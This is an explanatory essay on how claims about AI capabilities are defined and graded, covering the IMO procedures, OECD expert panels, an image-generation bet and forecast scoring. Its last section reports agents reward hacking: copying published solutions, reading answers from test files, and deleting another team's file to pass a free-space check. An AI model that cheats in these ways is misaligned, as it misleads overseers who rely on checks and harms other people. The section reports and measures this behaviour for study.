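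*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their definition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses an average instead. It counts a capability as present if the model's mean score over a range of queries and prompts is well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. Suppose a model scores 95% with one prompt and 5% with each of nine others, for an average of 14%. Harding and Sharadin would credit it with the capability, provided its answers were real attempts, but under the averaging definition the capability may not be present. *The Master Key Hypothesis* does, however, call abilities that the right prompt can bring out "latent", as opposed to "absent" ones that require further training. The average is more useful to someone who will type in an ordinary question, while the best prompt matters more to someone worried about misuse, because an attacker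 will look for it.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls a problem "feasible" for a given model if the model solves it with at least some minimum probability, rather than only by a lucky guess. In the 2016 survey, the word described what a lab could build, so two people can agree that a task is feasible and mean different things.

### Why a no needs more evidence than a yes

The claim that no system can do a task covers every system, prompt, set of tools and budget, so a single success refutes it. A failure shows only that one system didn't do the task with a particular prompt, set of tools and budget.

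The success has to be real. Harding and Sharadin describe research which found that BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of logical inference largely by following crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples the researchers wrote to make those rules fail. Another team found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect. Even so, checking a success usually means examining one system on one task. Checking a failure can't be finished in the same way, because someone may always find a better prompt.

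A model may also fail an item because of chance, ambiguous wording or a marking program that misread the answer. For these reasons, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The form of the test may add difficulty, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that these extra demands can hide a model's abilities.

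Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades by distinguishing *competence*, what a creature knows, from *performance*, what it does when tested. Firestone (2020) borrows this distinction in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Babies drop their toys, for example, but this may be only because they can't control their hands very well. They seem to know that things fall, since they stare longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them an object floating without support.

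Firestone argues that people and machines often take the same test under unequal conditions, and suggests three remedies. Researchers can give machines human limits, give humans machine limits, or adapt the task to each. Zhou and Firestone tried the second remedy with image recognition. Image-recognition programs confidently label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These labels are less absurd than they look, because the program must choose from a fixed list and can't answer "grey bars on a swirly background". When people had to choose from the same list, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

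In another case, people's accuracy at recognising an object in a small patch of a photograph collapsed once the patch shrank past a critical size, while machines' accuracy declined gradually. Researchers took this to be a fundamental difference between people and machines, but they had selected the patches using tests on humans. When another team selected patches using tests on machines, the machines' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

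Grading can also be unfair when it judges machines by an inflated idea of human competence, a practice Buckner (2019) warns against in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. A grader who marks a model down for one mistake in a long calculation should consider how many people would do the whole calculation correctly.

### How a better procedure turned a no into a yes

The failures on the 2025 IMO show how much a model's score can depend on the testing procedure. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions as soon as the problems come out, before the answers can enter training data. For the IMO, the project had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and pick the most promising one for human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. This procedure was already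 more generous than asking once, but a reasonable grader would still have concluded that none of these models could win a medal.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got a very different result with the same three models. They thought the limit on reasoning length was part of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per query, and proving even a trivial fact may take a few thousand. It almost always used all of them on its first draft.

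Huang and Yang's procedure spreads the work over many queries. The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it with a fresh allowance of tokens. With a different prompt, the same model checks the solution strictly and lists its errors and gaps. It then revises the solution and checks it again, until the solution passes five checks out of five or Huang and Yang give up on it. They switched off web search, code and all other tools. With each of the three models, the procedure solved five of the six problems, enough for gold that year. In early runs they had given Gemini general hints on two of the problems, such as to try induction, but it later solved both without hints, using more computing.

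Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure to get correct solutions, so their result doesn't show how often it works. The MathArena team provided some independent support by running Huang and Yang's public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, held after the code's release. The procedure scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human participants, while the model alone scored 57.7%, enough for 92nd.

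It is debatable whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could win gold at the IMO. Huang and Yang say their procedure brought out "latent capabilities" the model already had, while Harding and Sharadin's rule about complex chains of calls suggests that Huang and Yang had built a new system. Both views have some merit, because all the mathematics in the final proofs came from the model, but a student who typed in a problem and read the first reply would probably have got a bad proof. A grade for "Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's procedure" would avoid the dispute.

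All three models failed on the sixth problem. Huang and Yang took this as a sign that some kinds of combinatorial reasoning were still a significant hurdle for current models. They may have been right, but they had just shown how much a failure can depend on the procedure, and theirs was only one of the possible procedures.

### What would justify a no

Researchers can learn more from a model's failures by finding out which step went wrong. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) compares how a model does on a step unaided with how it does when researchers supply correct results for the earlier steps. If a model can't work out a company's profit from a chart but can do so once it has the figures, its trouble is reading the chart, and it would be wrong to conclude that it can't calculate profits. Harding and Sharadin suggest giving the model a small amount of extra training on the task. If the model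 then succeeds, it probably had the ability before the training, and if it still fails, there is a stronger case that it lacks the ability.

Some failures persist even when the test is fair. Firestone's animal example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people and taught sign language, since a chimpanzee's throat may be unsuited to speech. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. For machines, Firestone cites a study by Kim and colleagues, who trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Firestone checked the obvious ways the comparison could have been unfair. The networks chose between the same two answers as people did, the images were simple, and even ducklings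 can manage similar tasks. This supports a "no" about as well as any evidence could, but only for one family of networks, not for AI in general.

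## Grading scales and what "partly done" covers

After deciding what "can" means, a grader still has to choose a mark. The wording of the textbook exercise suggests two grades, "can" and "can't", but Russell and Norvig attached a condition or a reason to nearly every grade when they answered it in the 2010 instructor's manual. Several of their answers would be different today.

| Task | Grade in the manual | Condition or reason |
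|---|---|---|
| Table tennis | "A reasonable level of proficiency" | One robot, described in 1988 |
| Driving in Cairo | No | Cars relied on lane markings and predictable traffic |
| Driving in Victorville | Yes, to some extent | Some of the cars in one contest, with good visibility and well-behaved traffic and pedestrians |
| Groceries at the market | No | Robots could nearly do the separate parts, but nobody had joined them up |
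| Groceries on the Web | Yes | Particularly if the site's design doesn't change much |
| Bridge | Yes | At a "solid level" |
| New theorems | Yes | One example, a proof about Robbins algebras |
| Funny story | No | Funny only by accident, or when repeating memorised prose |
| Legal advice | Yes, in some cases | UK social security and nationality law, but not contract law |
| Spoken translation | Yes | "In a limited way" |
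| Complex surgery | Yes | Always under a doctor's command |

Someone who copied only the grades and counted table tennis as a yes would report that AI could do eight of the eleven tasks in 2010. Nobody could tell from this score that a doctor was in charge of every operation or that the driving took place in good weather.

The surgery grade is especially generous. The item asks for a complex operation, and according to the manual, robots could not yet plan and carry one out from start to finish, though they could drill holes in bone for artificial joints, suture and tie knots at superhuman levels. The market item got a no, although its case was rather similar. Robots could nearly move through a crowd, recognise the food and pick up a tomato without squashing it, but no robot could combine these skills. Partial ability is more useful in surgery, because a surgeon is there anyway to do the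 rest of the operation, whereas a robot that a shopper has to follow around the market saves the shopper little work. Still, a grader who applied one standard to both tasks would probably have given them the same grade.

The wording of a grade doesn't reliably show how much is missing. Legal advice is graded "Yes, in some cases", but the item requires advice in only one specialised area, so advice on social security law is enough to meet it. The theorem item gets a plain yes, although it requires *discovering* and proving new theorems. The program supplied only the proof, because the mathematician Herbert Robbins had posed the problem about Robbins algebras decades earlier.

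### Five meanings of "partly"

A checklist with three grades would probably mark several of these tasks "partly". The word can mean at least five things:

- AI does the task only in some settings, like the cars that needed good visibility in Victorville.
- AI does it only some of the time, like a program that writes an acceptable reply to 70 emails out of 100.
- AI does only some of the steps, like a robot that can find the tomatoes but can't pick them up.
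- AI does it only with human help, like the surgical robots.
- AI does the whole task at lower quality, like the Go programs of 2007, which could finish a game but lost to strong players.

More than one can apply at once. In 1995 a car called Navlab drove 5,000 km across the United States. According to Russell and Norvig, it steered itself for 98% of the trip, while a person worked the brakes and accelerator. Calling the trip "98% autonomous" would describe the steering but leave out the pedals. The remaining 2% of the steering comes to about 100 km.

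Two items marked "partly" may therefore describe very different abilities. Imagine two self-driving taxis. One drives perfectly in dry weather but can't drive in the rain. The other drives in any weather but makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in a hundred, and nobody can predict which. If it rains on one trip in a hundred, both taxis succeed 99% of the time. The taxi company could run the first without a driver on dry days, but the second would need a driver on every trip. The engineers' work would differ too, because they know the first taxi fails in the rain but may not know why the second fails.

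The grade "partly done" can cover both a rough translation, which a customer might accept because it's cheap, and the first two-thirds of an operation, which a patient can't accept. A grader can avoid most of this confusion by adding a few words, such as "partly (dry weather only)", which also let somebody check later whether the limitation has gone.

### What a cut-off does to the grade

A grader who turns a success rate into a yes or no needs a cut-off. Suppose an AI system answers customers' emails, and a checklist counts the task as done if more than half of the replies are good enough to send. In the first year 49 replies out of 100 are good enough, in the second year 51, and in the third year 99. The grade changes from no to yes in the second year, when bad replies fall from 51 to 49. It stays the same in the third year, when they fall from 49 to 1 and the staff who correct them have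 almost nothing left to correct.

A whole list can exaggerate the effect. If twenty items all rise from 49% to 51% in the same year, the checklist goes from no tasks done to twenty, and a later rise to 99% on every item doesn't change the count.

In the desert races for robot cars that DARPA held before its Victorville contest, the finish line was a natural cut-off between success and failure. In 2004 the best car covered 12 km of the 240 km course, but a car that broke down 1 km from the end would also have failed. Five teams finished in 2005, though Russell and Norvig note that the new course was shorter, at 212 km, with fewer curves and wider roads. The grade for "finish the race" went from no to yes in a year partly because the cars were better and partly, it seems, because the race was easier.

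With a middle grade, a small change in performance can still change the grade. If "partly" runs from 20% to 80%, the rise from 49% to 51% no longer changes the grade, but a rise from 79% to 81% does. "Partly" also covers both a system that gets one reply in five right and one that gets four in five right.

A cut-off is most useful when it matches a decision. A company that wants to send replies without checking them might need 99%, while one whose staff edit every draft might accept 51%. If readers have different decisions to make, it's better to publish the success rate and let them apply their own cut-offs.

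### "Maybe" in two OECD studies

Two studies for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, show how much results depend on how a middle grade is handled. In both, computer scientists judged whether AI could answer questions from the Survey of Adult Skills, a test of everyday literacy and numeracy. One literacy question asks which book in a list of search results criticises both sides of the argument over genetically modified food. The test sorts questions into levels of difficulty, up to Level 5, and places adults at the level where they answer about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

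Elliott (2017) reported on the first study in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*. Eleven computer scientists met in 2016 and graded each question yes, maybe or no. They judged, without running any programs, what developers could achieve with existing techniques in about a year for no more than $1 million.

In a later account, *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work*, Elliott (2018) reports that the experts' average judgement put AI at about Level 2 in literacy. The result stayed the same when he left out answers that experts were unsure about, questions with low agreement, or the experts with the most extreme views. For a reasonable upper bound, he then counted AI as able to answer a question if at least three of the eleven experts thought so, in case only a few of them knew about a new technique. This put AI close to Level 3, which is also where three of the experts forecast it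 would be in ten years.

Lowering the bar to three votes made a big difference, because half of working-age adults in the United States score at Level 2 or below, but 88% score at Level 3 or below. Both results are worth reporting, since averaging can override the only people who know about a new method, while three mistaken people are enough to meet the lower bar.

The 2017 report also shows how easily a qualification gets dropped. In the summary, Elliott says that 62% of workers in OECD countries use these skills daily at a level that computers are "close to reproducing". In the foreword, Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, writes that two-thirds of workers use them at a level "on a par with that of computers".

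The second study, the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), used a finer scale. In 2021, eleven experts, six of them from the first panel, answered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or "don't know" for each question. Four specialists in mathematical reasoning graded the numeracy questions in 2022.

These percentages mainly measure how confident the expert is, rather than how much of the task AI can do. An answer of 0% means that the expert is quite certain AI can't do the task, and 25% means that it probably can't. An expert who is certain that AI can do exactly half of the task has no suitable answer. In the 2016 study, AI got its lowest rating on a question about counting bottles in a picture. The counting was easy for a machine, but the packaging hid many of the bottles. The OECD therefore added an open question about which parts of a task AI could do, and its answers are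 closer to what most readers would understand by "partly".

The 50% answer carried the label "Maybe", and the OECD counted it in different ways. This table gives the share of questions that AI could answer according to most of the experts, and the number of questions on which at least two-thirds of them agreed:

| Counting rule | Literacy score | Literacy questions with two-thirds agreement (of 57) | Numeracy score | Numeracy questions with two-thirds agreement (of 56) |
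|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 100% are yes, 0% and 25% are no, Maybe is left out | 80% | 48 | 66% | 18 |
| The same, but 25% and 75% have less weight | 81% | 30 | 67% | 3 |
| The same again, but Maybe is half a yes | 83% | 42 | 73% | 8 |

The literacy score barely changes with the rule for counting Maybe answers. In numeracy, counting Maybe as half a yes raises the score by six percentage points, and under every rule the experts reached two-thirds agreement on fewer than a third of the questions.

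Both ways of treating Maybe have drawbacks. The OECD left it out of one calculation because it isn't a meaningful evaluation of AI, and counted it as half a yes in another because some experts had used it to mean an uncertain yes. But other experts may have meant an uncertain no, and half a yes would misrepresent them. Leaving Maybe out means that fewer experts decide the grade. On ten of the literacy questions, at least four experts answered "Maybe" or "Don't know", which left at most seven of the eleven to decide it.

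The experts were more divided about numeracy than about literacy, but they were less likely to say that they were unsure. The average majority was 62% of the experts in numeracy and 78% in literacy, yet "Maybe" and "Don't know" made up 12% of the numeracy answers and 20% of the literacy answers.

A checklist can therefore end up with a middle grade that hardly anyone on the panel gave. One literacy question showed two bar charts and asked which two countries had values within a certain range. The OECD reports that the experts split evenly on several questions with graphs, and discussed this one at length. The optimists argued that developers could train a program on enough similar charts within the budget. The pessimists had in mind a general system that could handle charts, pictures and text, and no such system existed yet. If a panel divides evenly between a confident yes and a confident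 no, its average is 50%, and a grade of "partly" would mostly reflect the panel's disagreement rather than what AI can do.

Both camps of experts seemed to agree that developers could pass the numeracy test with a collection of narrow programs, and that AI with general mathematical ability was still out of reach. Splitting the item into one for narrow programs and one for a general system might have produced a clear yes and a clear no. A middle grade helps when graders agree that AI can do a specific part of a task, as with the surgical robots. When they disagree about what the item means, it's better to rewrite the item, and when they disagree about the facts, it's better to publish the votes.

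A finer scale didn't help much in comparing the two studies either. To match the answers from 2016, the OECD had to merge 0% with 25% and 75% with 100%, leaving only no, maybe and yes. On these merged grades, the literacy score rose from 55% to 80% in five years, which fits the arrival of large language models, but the numeracy score fell by 14 percentage points, which the OECD considers implausible. Vasile Rus, an expert who took part both times, lowered his average numeracy rating from 70% to 2%. He explained that he had assumed a more general system the second time.

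### Levels with descriptions

A scale can also describe each step in words. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) grades nine broad abilities instead of individual tasks, because work involves thousands of tasks and most of them mix several skills. Each ability has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that researchers solved long ago, such as the retrieval Google Search does, and Level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts helped write the scales, using test results where available and judgement elsewhere.

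The experts rated AI as of November 2024 at Level 3 for language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. They rated it at Level 2 for social interaction, problem solving, metacognition and critical thinking, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. The descriptions of these levels are much more informative than a grade of "partly". Level 3 for vision means coping with some variation in lighting and in the appearance of objects. Level 2 for manipulation means handling objects of various shapes in a controlled space with little or moderate clutter and no time limit.

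A grader still has to decide how much of a description a system must satisfy. The OECD requires "most aspects" of a level in one chapter but refers to "all aspects" in another, where it allows that a particular system may lack some. The experts considered language models to be on the threshold between Levels 2 and 3 because the models invented facts, reasoned poorly and couldn't learn as they went along. The models received a 3 because they had most of the other abilities at that level. They would have received a 2 if the rule had been "all".

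Two systems at the same level can also have very different abilities. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at Level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o has a good social memory but no body and little social perception, while AIBO has a body and basic perception but is much worse at solving problems. The nine ratings also describe more than one system. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, is the OECD's example of Level 3 creativity, but language models are typically at Level 2.

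The OECD built its scales with past achievements at the bottom and unsolved problems at the top, which it says is partly why all the ratings are 2s and 3s. Level 3 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean 60% of the way to human ability. The levels also aren't consistent across abilities. Critical evaluation of knowledge, which would help a model avoid inventing facts, appears at Level 3 of the metacognition scale, but critical thinking appears only at Level 5 of the language scale. The OECD says it may need to harmonise these.

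This makes it risky to do arithmetic with the levels. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a later working paper, compares the nine ratings with what different occupations require and calculates a "gap" for each occupation. The gaps are smallest in routine information processing and administrative work. That is plausible, but any such single index depends on assuming how much a step on one scale is worth compared with a step on another.

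The ratings are also two years old, which is a long time in AI. The OECD planned the first update for early 2026, but in July it still described the indicators as a beta version on the report's page.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead compare AI with people who have the relevant skill. They would compare a system's English writing, for example, with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Level 0 is "No AI". An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one at least the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

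Morris and colleagues grade breadth separately from performance by distinguishing narrow systems from general ones. They classed the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT as general but only "Emerging". ChatGPT was already "Competent" at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but a general system must perform at a given level on most tasks to be rated at that level.

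Percentile-based levels still have cut-offs, so a system goes up a level when it moves from the 49th percentile to the 51st, but not when it moves from the 51st to the 89th. The OECD objects that definitions such as outperforming "100% of humans" on all tasks are abstract and hard to measure in practice. That's reasonable, though the OECD's own Level 5, which requires every aspect of a human ability, isn't obviously easier to test.

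Morris and colleagues also have a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from AI as a tool under a person's control to AI as an independent agent. With three scales, they can record lower quality, narrow scope and human help separately, whereas a checklist might use "partly" for all of them. A surgical robot from 2010 could get a high grade for suturing and a low one for autonomy, without anyone having to combine the two into a single yes or no.

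## Who gives the grade, and how far graders agree

Two people can apply the same scale to the same result and still give different grades. This happened several times during a bet about five pictures, even though the two sides had agreed on the wording and named a judge beforehand.

### The image bet

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator. It was good at style but bad at *compositionality*, or putting the parts of a picture together as the prompt describes. If a prompt called for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick might end up on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of this. A reader called Vitor thought the problem went much deeper, because such systems had no internal model of the world, and the two bet $100 on it.

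Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, they would give the best available image model five prompts:

- **Raven:** a woman in a library, drawn as stained glass. On her shoulder is a raven with a key in its mouth.
- **Cat:** an oil painting, set in a factory, of a man "looking at a cat wearing a top hat".
- **Llama:** a digital art picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
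- **Fox:** a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick.
- **Farmer:** pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

The model would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts, and would pass a prompt if at least one picture was "correct in every particular". Alexander needed three passes to win. If he and Vitor disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide. Ten attempts was generous, but the standard for detail was so strict that a picture could fail over one word of the prompt.

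In September 2022, Google let Alexander try the prompts on Imagen, a model the public couldn't yet use. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so robots replaced them. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander (2022) passed the cat, the llama and the farmer. He admitted that the last was only "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer", in a little hat, but accepted it because the original bet hadn't mentioned robots. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, giving it no credit for a farmer standing in front of a cathedral instead of inside it. Both decisions are defensible, but the lenient one gave him the third pass he needed to win.

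His readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, had ten of its workers grade the pictures. Nine approved one of the cat pictures, five approved the best llama picture, and nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Surge concluded that only the cat prompt had clearly passed, and Alexander agreed to let the bet run. With one more vote for the llama, two prompts would have passed, so his claim depended on the farmer, where none of the ten agreed with him. When Surge had 20 workers compare Imagen's pictures with new ones from DALL-E 2, they slightly preferred DALL-E 2's robot farmers.

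Surge AI had five workers grade a new round in January 2024. According to the company, all 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed. DALL-E 3 passed two prompts, one fewer than the bet required, with nine acceptable pictures of the cat and two of the farmer. Users of a prediction market had put a 62% chance on Chen declaring the bet won, and some were furious with him.

| Pictures | Graders | Prompts passed | Score |
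|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Alexander | None | 0/5 |
| Imagen, September 2022 | Alexander | Cat, llama, farmer | 3/5 |
| The same Imagen pictures | Ten Surge workers | Cat (llama tied) | 1/5 |
| DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Five Surge workers | Cat, farmer | 2/5 |
| Imagen 3, December 2024 | Alexander | Cat, llama, farmer | 3/5 |
| GPT-4o, June 2025 | Alexander and Gwern | All five | 5/5 |

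Alexander himself judged that Imagen 3 had won him the bet by December 2024. He tried to get Chen to confirm this but couldn't reach him. Six months later, GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Looking back, Alexander thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some of the pictures right by coincidence.

### "Red", "holding" and "on its tail"

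Basketballs are usually orange, and no exact point separates orange from red. In 2022, most of Imagen's basketballs looked orange to Surge's workers. In 2024, the ball's colour was the biggest problem in DALL-E 3's pictures of farmers, and even the balls that passed could have been redder. GPT-4o's winning picture had a yellow tint overall, and Gwern was "willing to call the ball 'red'" after allowing for that.

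"Holding" caused trouble with both the fox and the basketball. Imagen drew a fox standing on the astronaut's hand and a ball that seemed to hover above the robot's hand. DALL-E 3 came close twice with the fox. In one picture, the fox wore lipstick but seemed to float in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but it was unclear whether the fox wore lipstick.

The llama picture that split the graders had a globe near the animal's rear. Some graders who failed it didn't think the globe was a bell, some suspected that the robot was holding the globe, and some thought the rider looked more like a teenager than a child. Two graders could therefore both vote no but disagree about what was wrong. The cat prompt was grammatically ambiguous because the top hat could belong to the man, although most of Surge's workers thought the cat should be wearing it.

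Knowing the prompt also affects what a grader sees. In Surge AI's first write-up, the writer admitted to expecting the fox to be held and not noticing that it was standing, so Surge showed some pictures to workers who hadn't seen the prompts. In the second of DALL-E 3's near misses, one worker saw what looked like a cherry in the fox's mouth and another saw its tongue sticking out, but neither mentioned lipstick.

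Asking people to describe a picture is a good way to check a doubtful detail, but it's too strict a test of the whole picture because people leave things out. The sample descriptions of an Imagen cat picture didn't mention a factory or a robot looking at the cat, although most graders had approved pictures for that prompt.

### What winning the bet settled

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. Because the five prompts had been public for three years, a model could have memorised them, or its developers could have trained it on similar examples, without solving the general problem.

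Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. He also reported one success, a nightclub scene of a scientist holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it, and he thought the model was much better than DALL-E 2. He offered Alexander a new bet that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

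Alexander himself had found a prompt that GPT-4o couldn't get quite right. He had asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder. The raven was to hold a key in its mouth, and the fox was to be reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet. Alexander compared the model to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once, and he expected models to manage once they could draw a picture in stages and check each stage against the prompt.

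These failures are enough to show that GPT-4o hadn't mastered compositionality. They don't show how often it went wrong, because Marcus looked for prompts that would defeat it and Alexander wanted a really hard one. Alexander and Marcus agree about the pictures and who won. Their disagreement comes from the item's name. Alexander introduced the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality", although the terms required only three prompts out of five. In June 2025 the right grade was yes for "passes three of these five prompts" and no for "masters image compositionality".

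### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions about life in 2009 and 2019. In 2020 the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the 2019 predictions into 105 statements and asked volunteers to grade each one from 1 to 5 (true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false, false). Thirty-four people responded, 24 of whom graded every statement, giving 3,078 judgements in total.

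Armstrong told the graders to judge the predictions in Kurzweil's book against the world as it was in 2019. This mattered because the pandemic had just moved lessons and meetings online. One reader pointed out that the pandemic had turned two of the predictions from false to true.

About half of all judgements were "false" and another 15% were "weakly false". "True" and "weakly true" each made up about 12%, and "cannot decide" made up about 10%.

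Armstrong measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the grades for each statement. This is 0 if everybody gives the same grade, and 2 if half the assessors say "true" and half say "false". The average was 0.97, roughly what we would see if half said "true" and half said "cannot decide". The assessors agreed completely on only five statements, all of which they graded false. These were about virtual reality and lifelike communication at a distance, such as phone calls that routinely include three-dimensional images.

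The assessors disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about a statement that computation is "everywhere", so a student's lack of a computer is "rarely an issue". Armstrong suspected that they interpreted "everywhere" and "rarely" differently. One assessor might grade the statement false because of a poor school district, while another might be thinking of the average student.

The statement that electronic devices had "fully replaced" rotating memories, such as hard disks, came next, at 1.6. Armstrong thought this was simply false. It was false if "fully" is read strictly, because computers with hard disks were still in use. An assessor whose own new laptop had no hard disk might have graded the statement more generously.

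The statement with the most "cannot decide" answers was that people now "fully recognized" that the brain has many specialised regions. Readers pointed out that this was known long before 1999. The assessors presumably had no trouble with the facts, but it's hard to judge whether a prediction came true when it's unclear what was supposed to change.

### Grading your own predictions

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had already run a similar exercise on 172 statements about 2009. Nine volunteers he recruited judged the statements "true" or "weakly true" 42% of the time and "false" or "weakly false" 46% of the time. A separate group from Youtopia, a site where volunteers earn points, was harsher, with 30% true and 57% false. Kurzweil's own assessments had found 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%) in one and 127 of 147 (86%) in another.

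The two independent groups' grades were 12 percentage points apart, but even the lower of Kurzweil's own figures is 44 points above the higher of theirs. He had an interest in the result, but commenters on Armstrong's results also suggested more innocent explanations. Kurzweil knew what he had meant by a vague sentence, whereas the volunteers had to guess. They may not have heard of some technologies that already existed, and he may have thought some were more widespread than they were. If a prediction has the form "X is Y", one grader may require it to be true always, another usually, and another at least once.

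Kurzweil and Armstrong also divided the text differently, which can change the score even when graders agree on the facts. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer graded the first part false and the second true. That scores one out of two if the parts count as separate predictions, but zero if they count as a single prediction, because half of it is wrong. The volunteer complained that the second part was only trivially true, since local roads were already conventional.

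The effect grows with the number of parts. Suppose a forecaster makes predictions with four parts each, and each part has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others. The forecaster scores about 80% if we grade the parts separately but only 41% (0.8⁴) if all four must be true.

Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also lower a score. A commenter noted that if three statements depend on a fourth that turns out to be false, the forecaster gets four failures instead of one.

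Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong graded ten of the 2009 predictions himself and found five true to some extent. A reader who regraded the same ten counted only one or two. The reader thought the main reason for the difference was that Armstrong gave "weakly true" to a prediction that was mostly right, while the reader required every part to be right. Both rules are reasonable, but someone who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick whichever gives the score they prefer.

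### Letting a program give the grade

A test program avoids many of these arguments by applying the same rule every time. In software, it typically runs the new code and checks the output. But the tests may cover less than the checklist item does.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares grading by tests with human review. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, had an agent running on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the developers' own tests, which the agent couldn't see, in 38% of attempts. METR then read 15 of the submissions and found that the projects couldn't use any of them without further work.

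That comparison looks worse than it is, because 11 of the 15 had failed the tests anyway. The four that passed had problems that the tests missed. One had a fault in its main function, three had poor documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would take an average of 26 minutes to fix these submissions, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on the tasks. So the agent may have saved a good deal of work, even though a strict grader would have marked every task as not done.

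Four submissions is a very small sample, and the reviewers didn't run the projects. In work published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three other projects, who decide what those projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the automatic tests. To measure their own consistency, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know which changes came from AI.

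The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human changes. This was partly because they had to work without their usual automatic checks, but the figure also reflects how much such decisions vary. The researchers therefore scored each model relative to that 68%, so that they didn't blame the AI for every rejection. A model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

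The maintainers rejected work for reasons ranging from untidy code to changes that didn't fix the problem. The agents, all running on models from 2024 and 2025, had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and try again, so the results don't show that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Still, a grader who relied on the tests would have counted a lot of unacceptable work as finished.

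### When a pass is a cheat

An agent can also satisfy a task's checks while violating the task's intent, which is called *reward hacking*. In several of METR's runs, the agent found the human developer's solution online. METR excluded those runs, but the copied code could have counted as a success if nobody had read the logs.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The measure covers 20 models, and each score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two of Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the other scores, which range from 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and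 Claude Opus 5.5 to 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank mean little, but error couldn't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. In one of the cheats, which Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A program that checked only the free space would have marked this task as done.

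Gray Swan's figures are shares of all runs, so we can't use them to work out how many *successes* were genuine. Kouremetis (2026) reports this for 23 cybersecurity tasks in *Every Model Cheats*. The average pass rate across 22 models was 41.5%, but only 26.1% once passes that involved cheating were excluded, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Some models looked up published solutions, and others read the answer from the test system's files.

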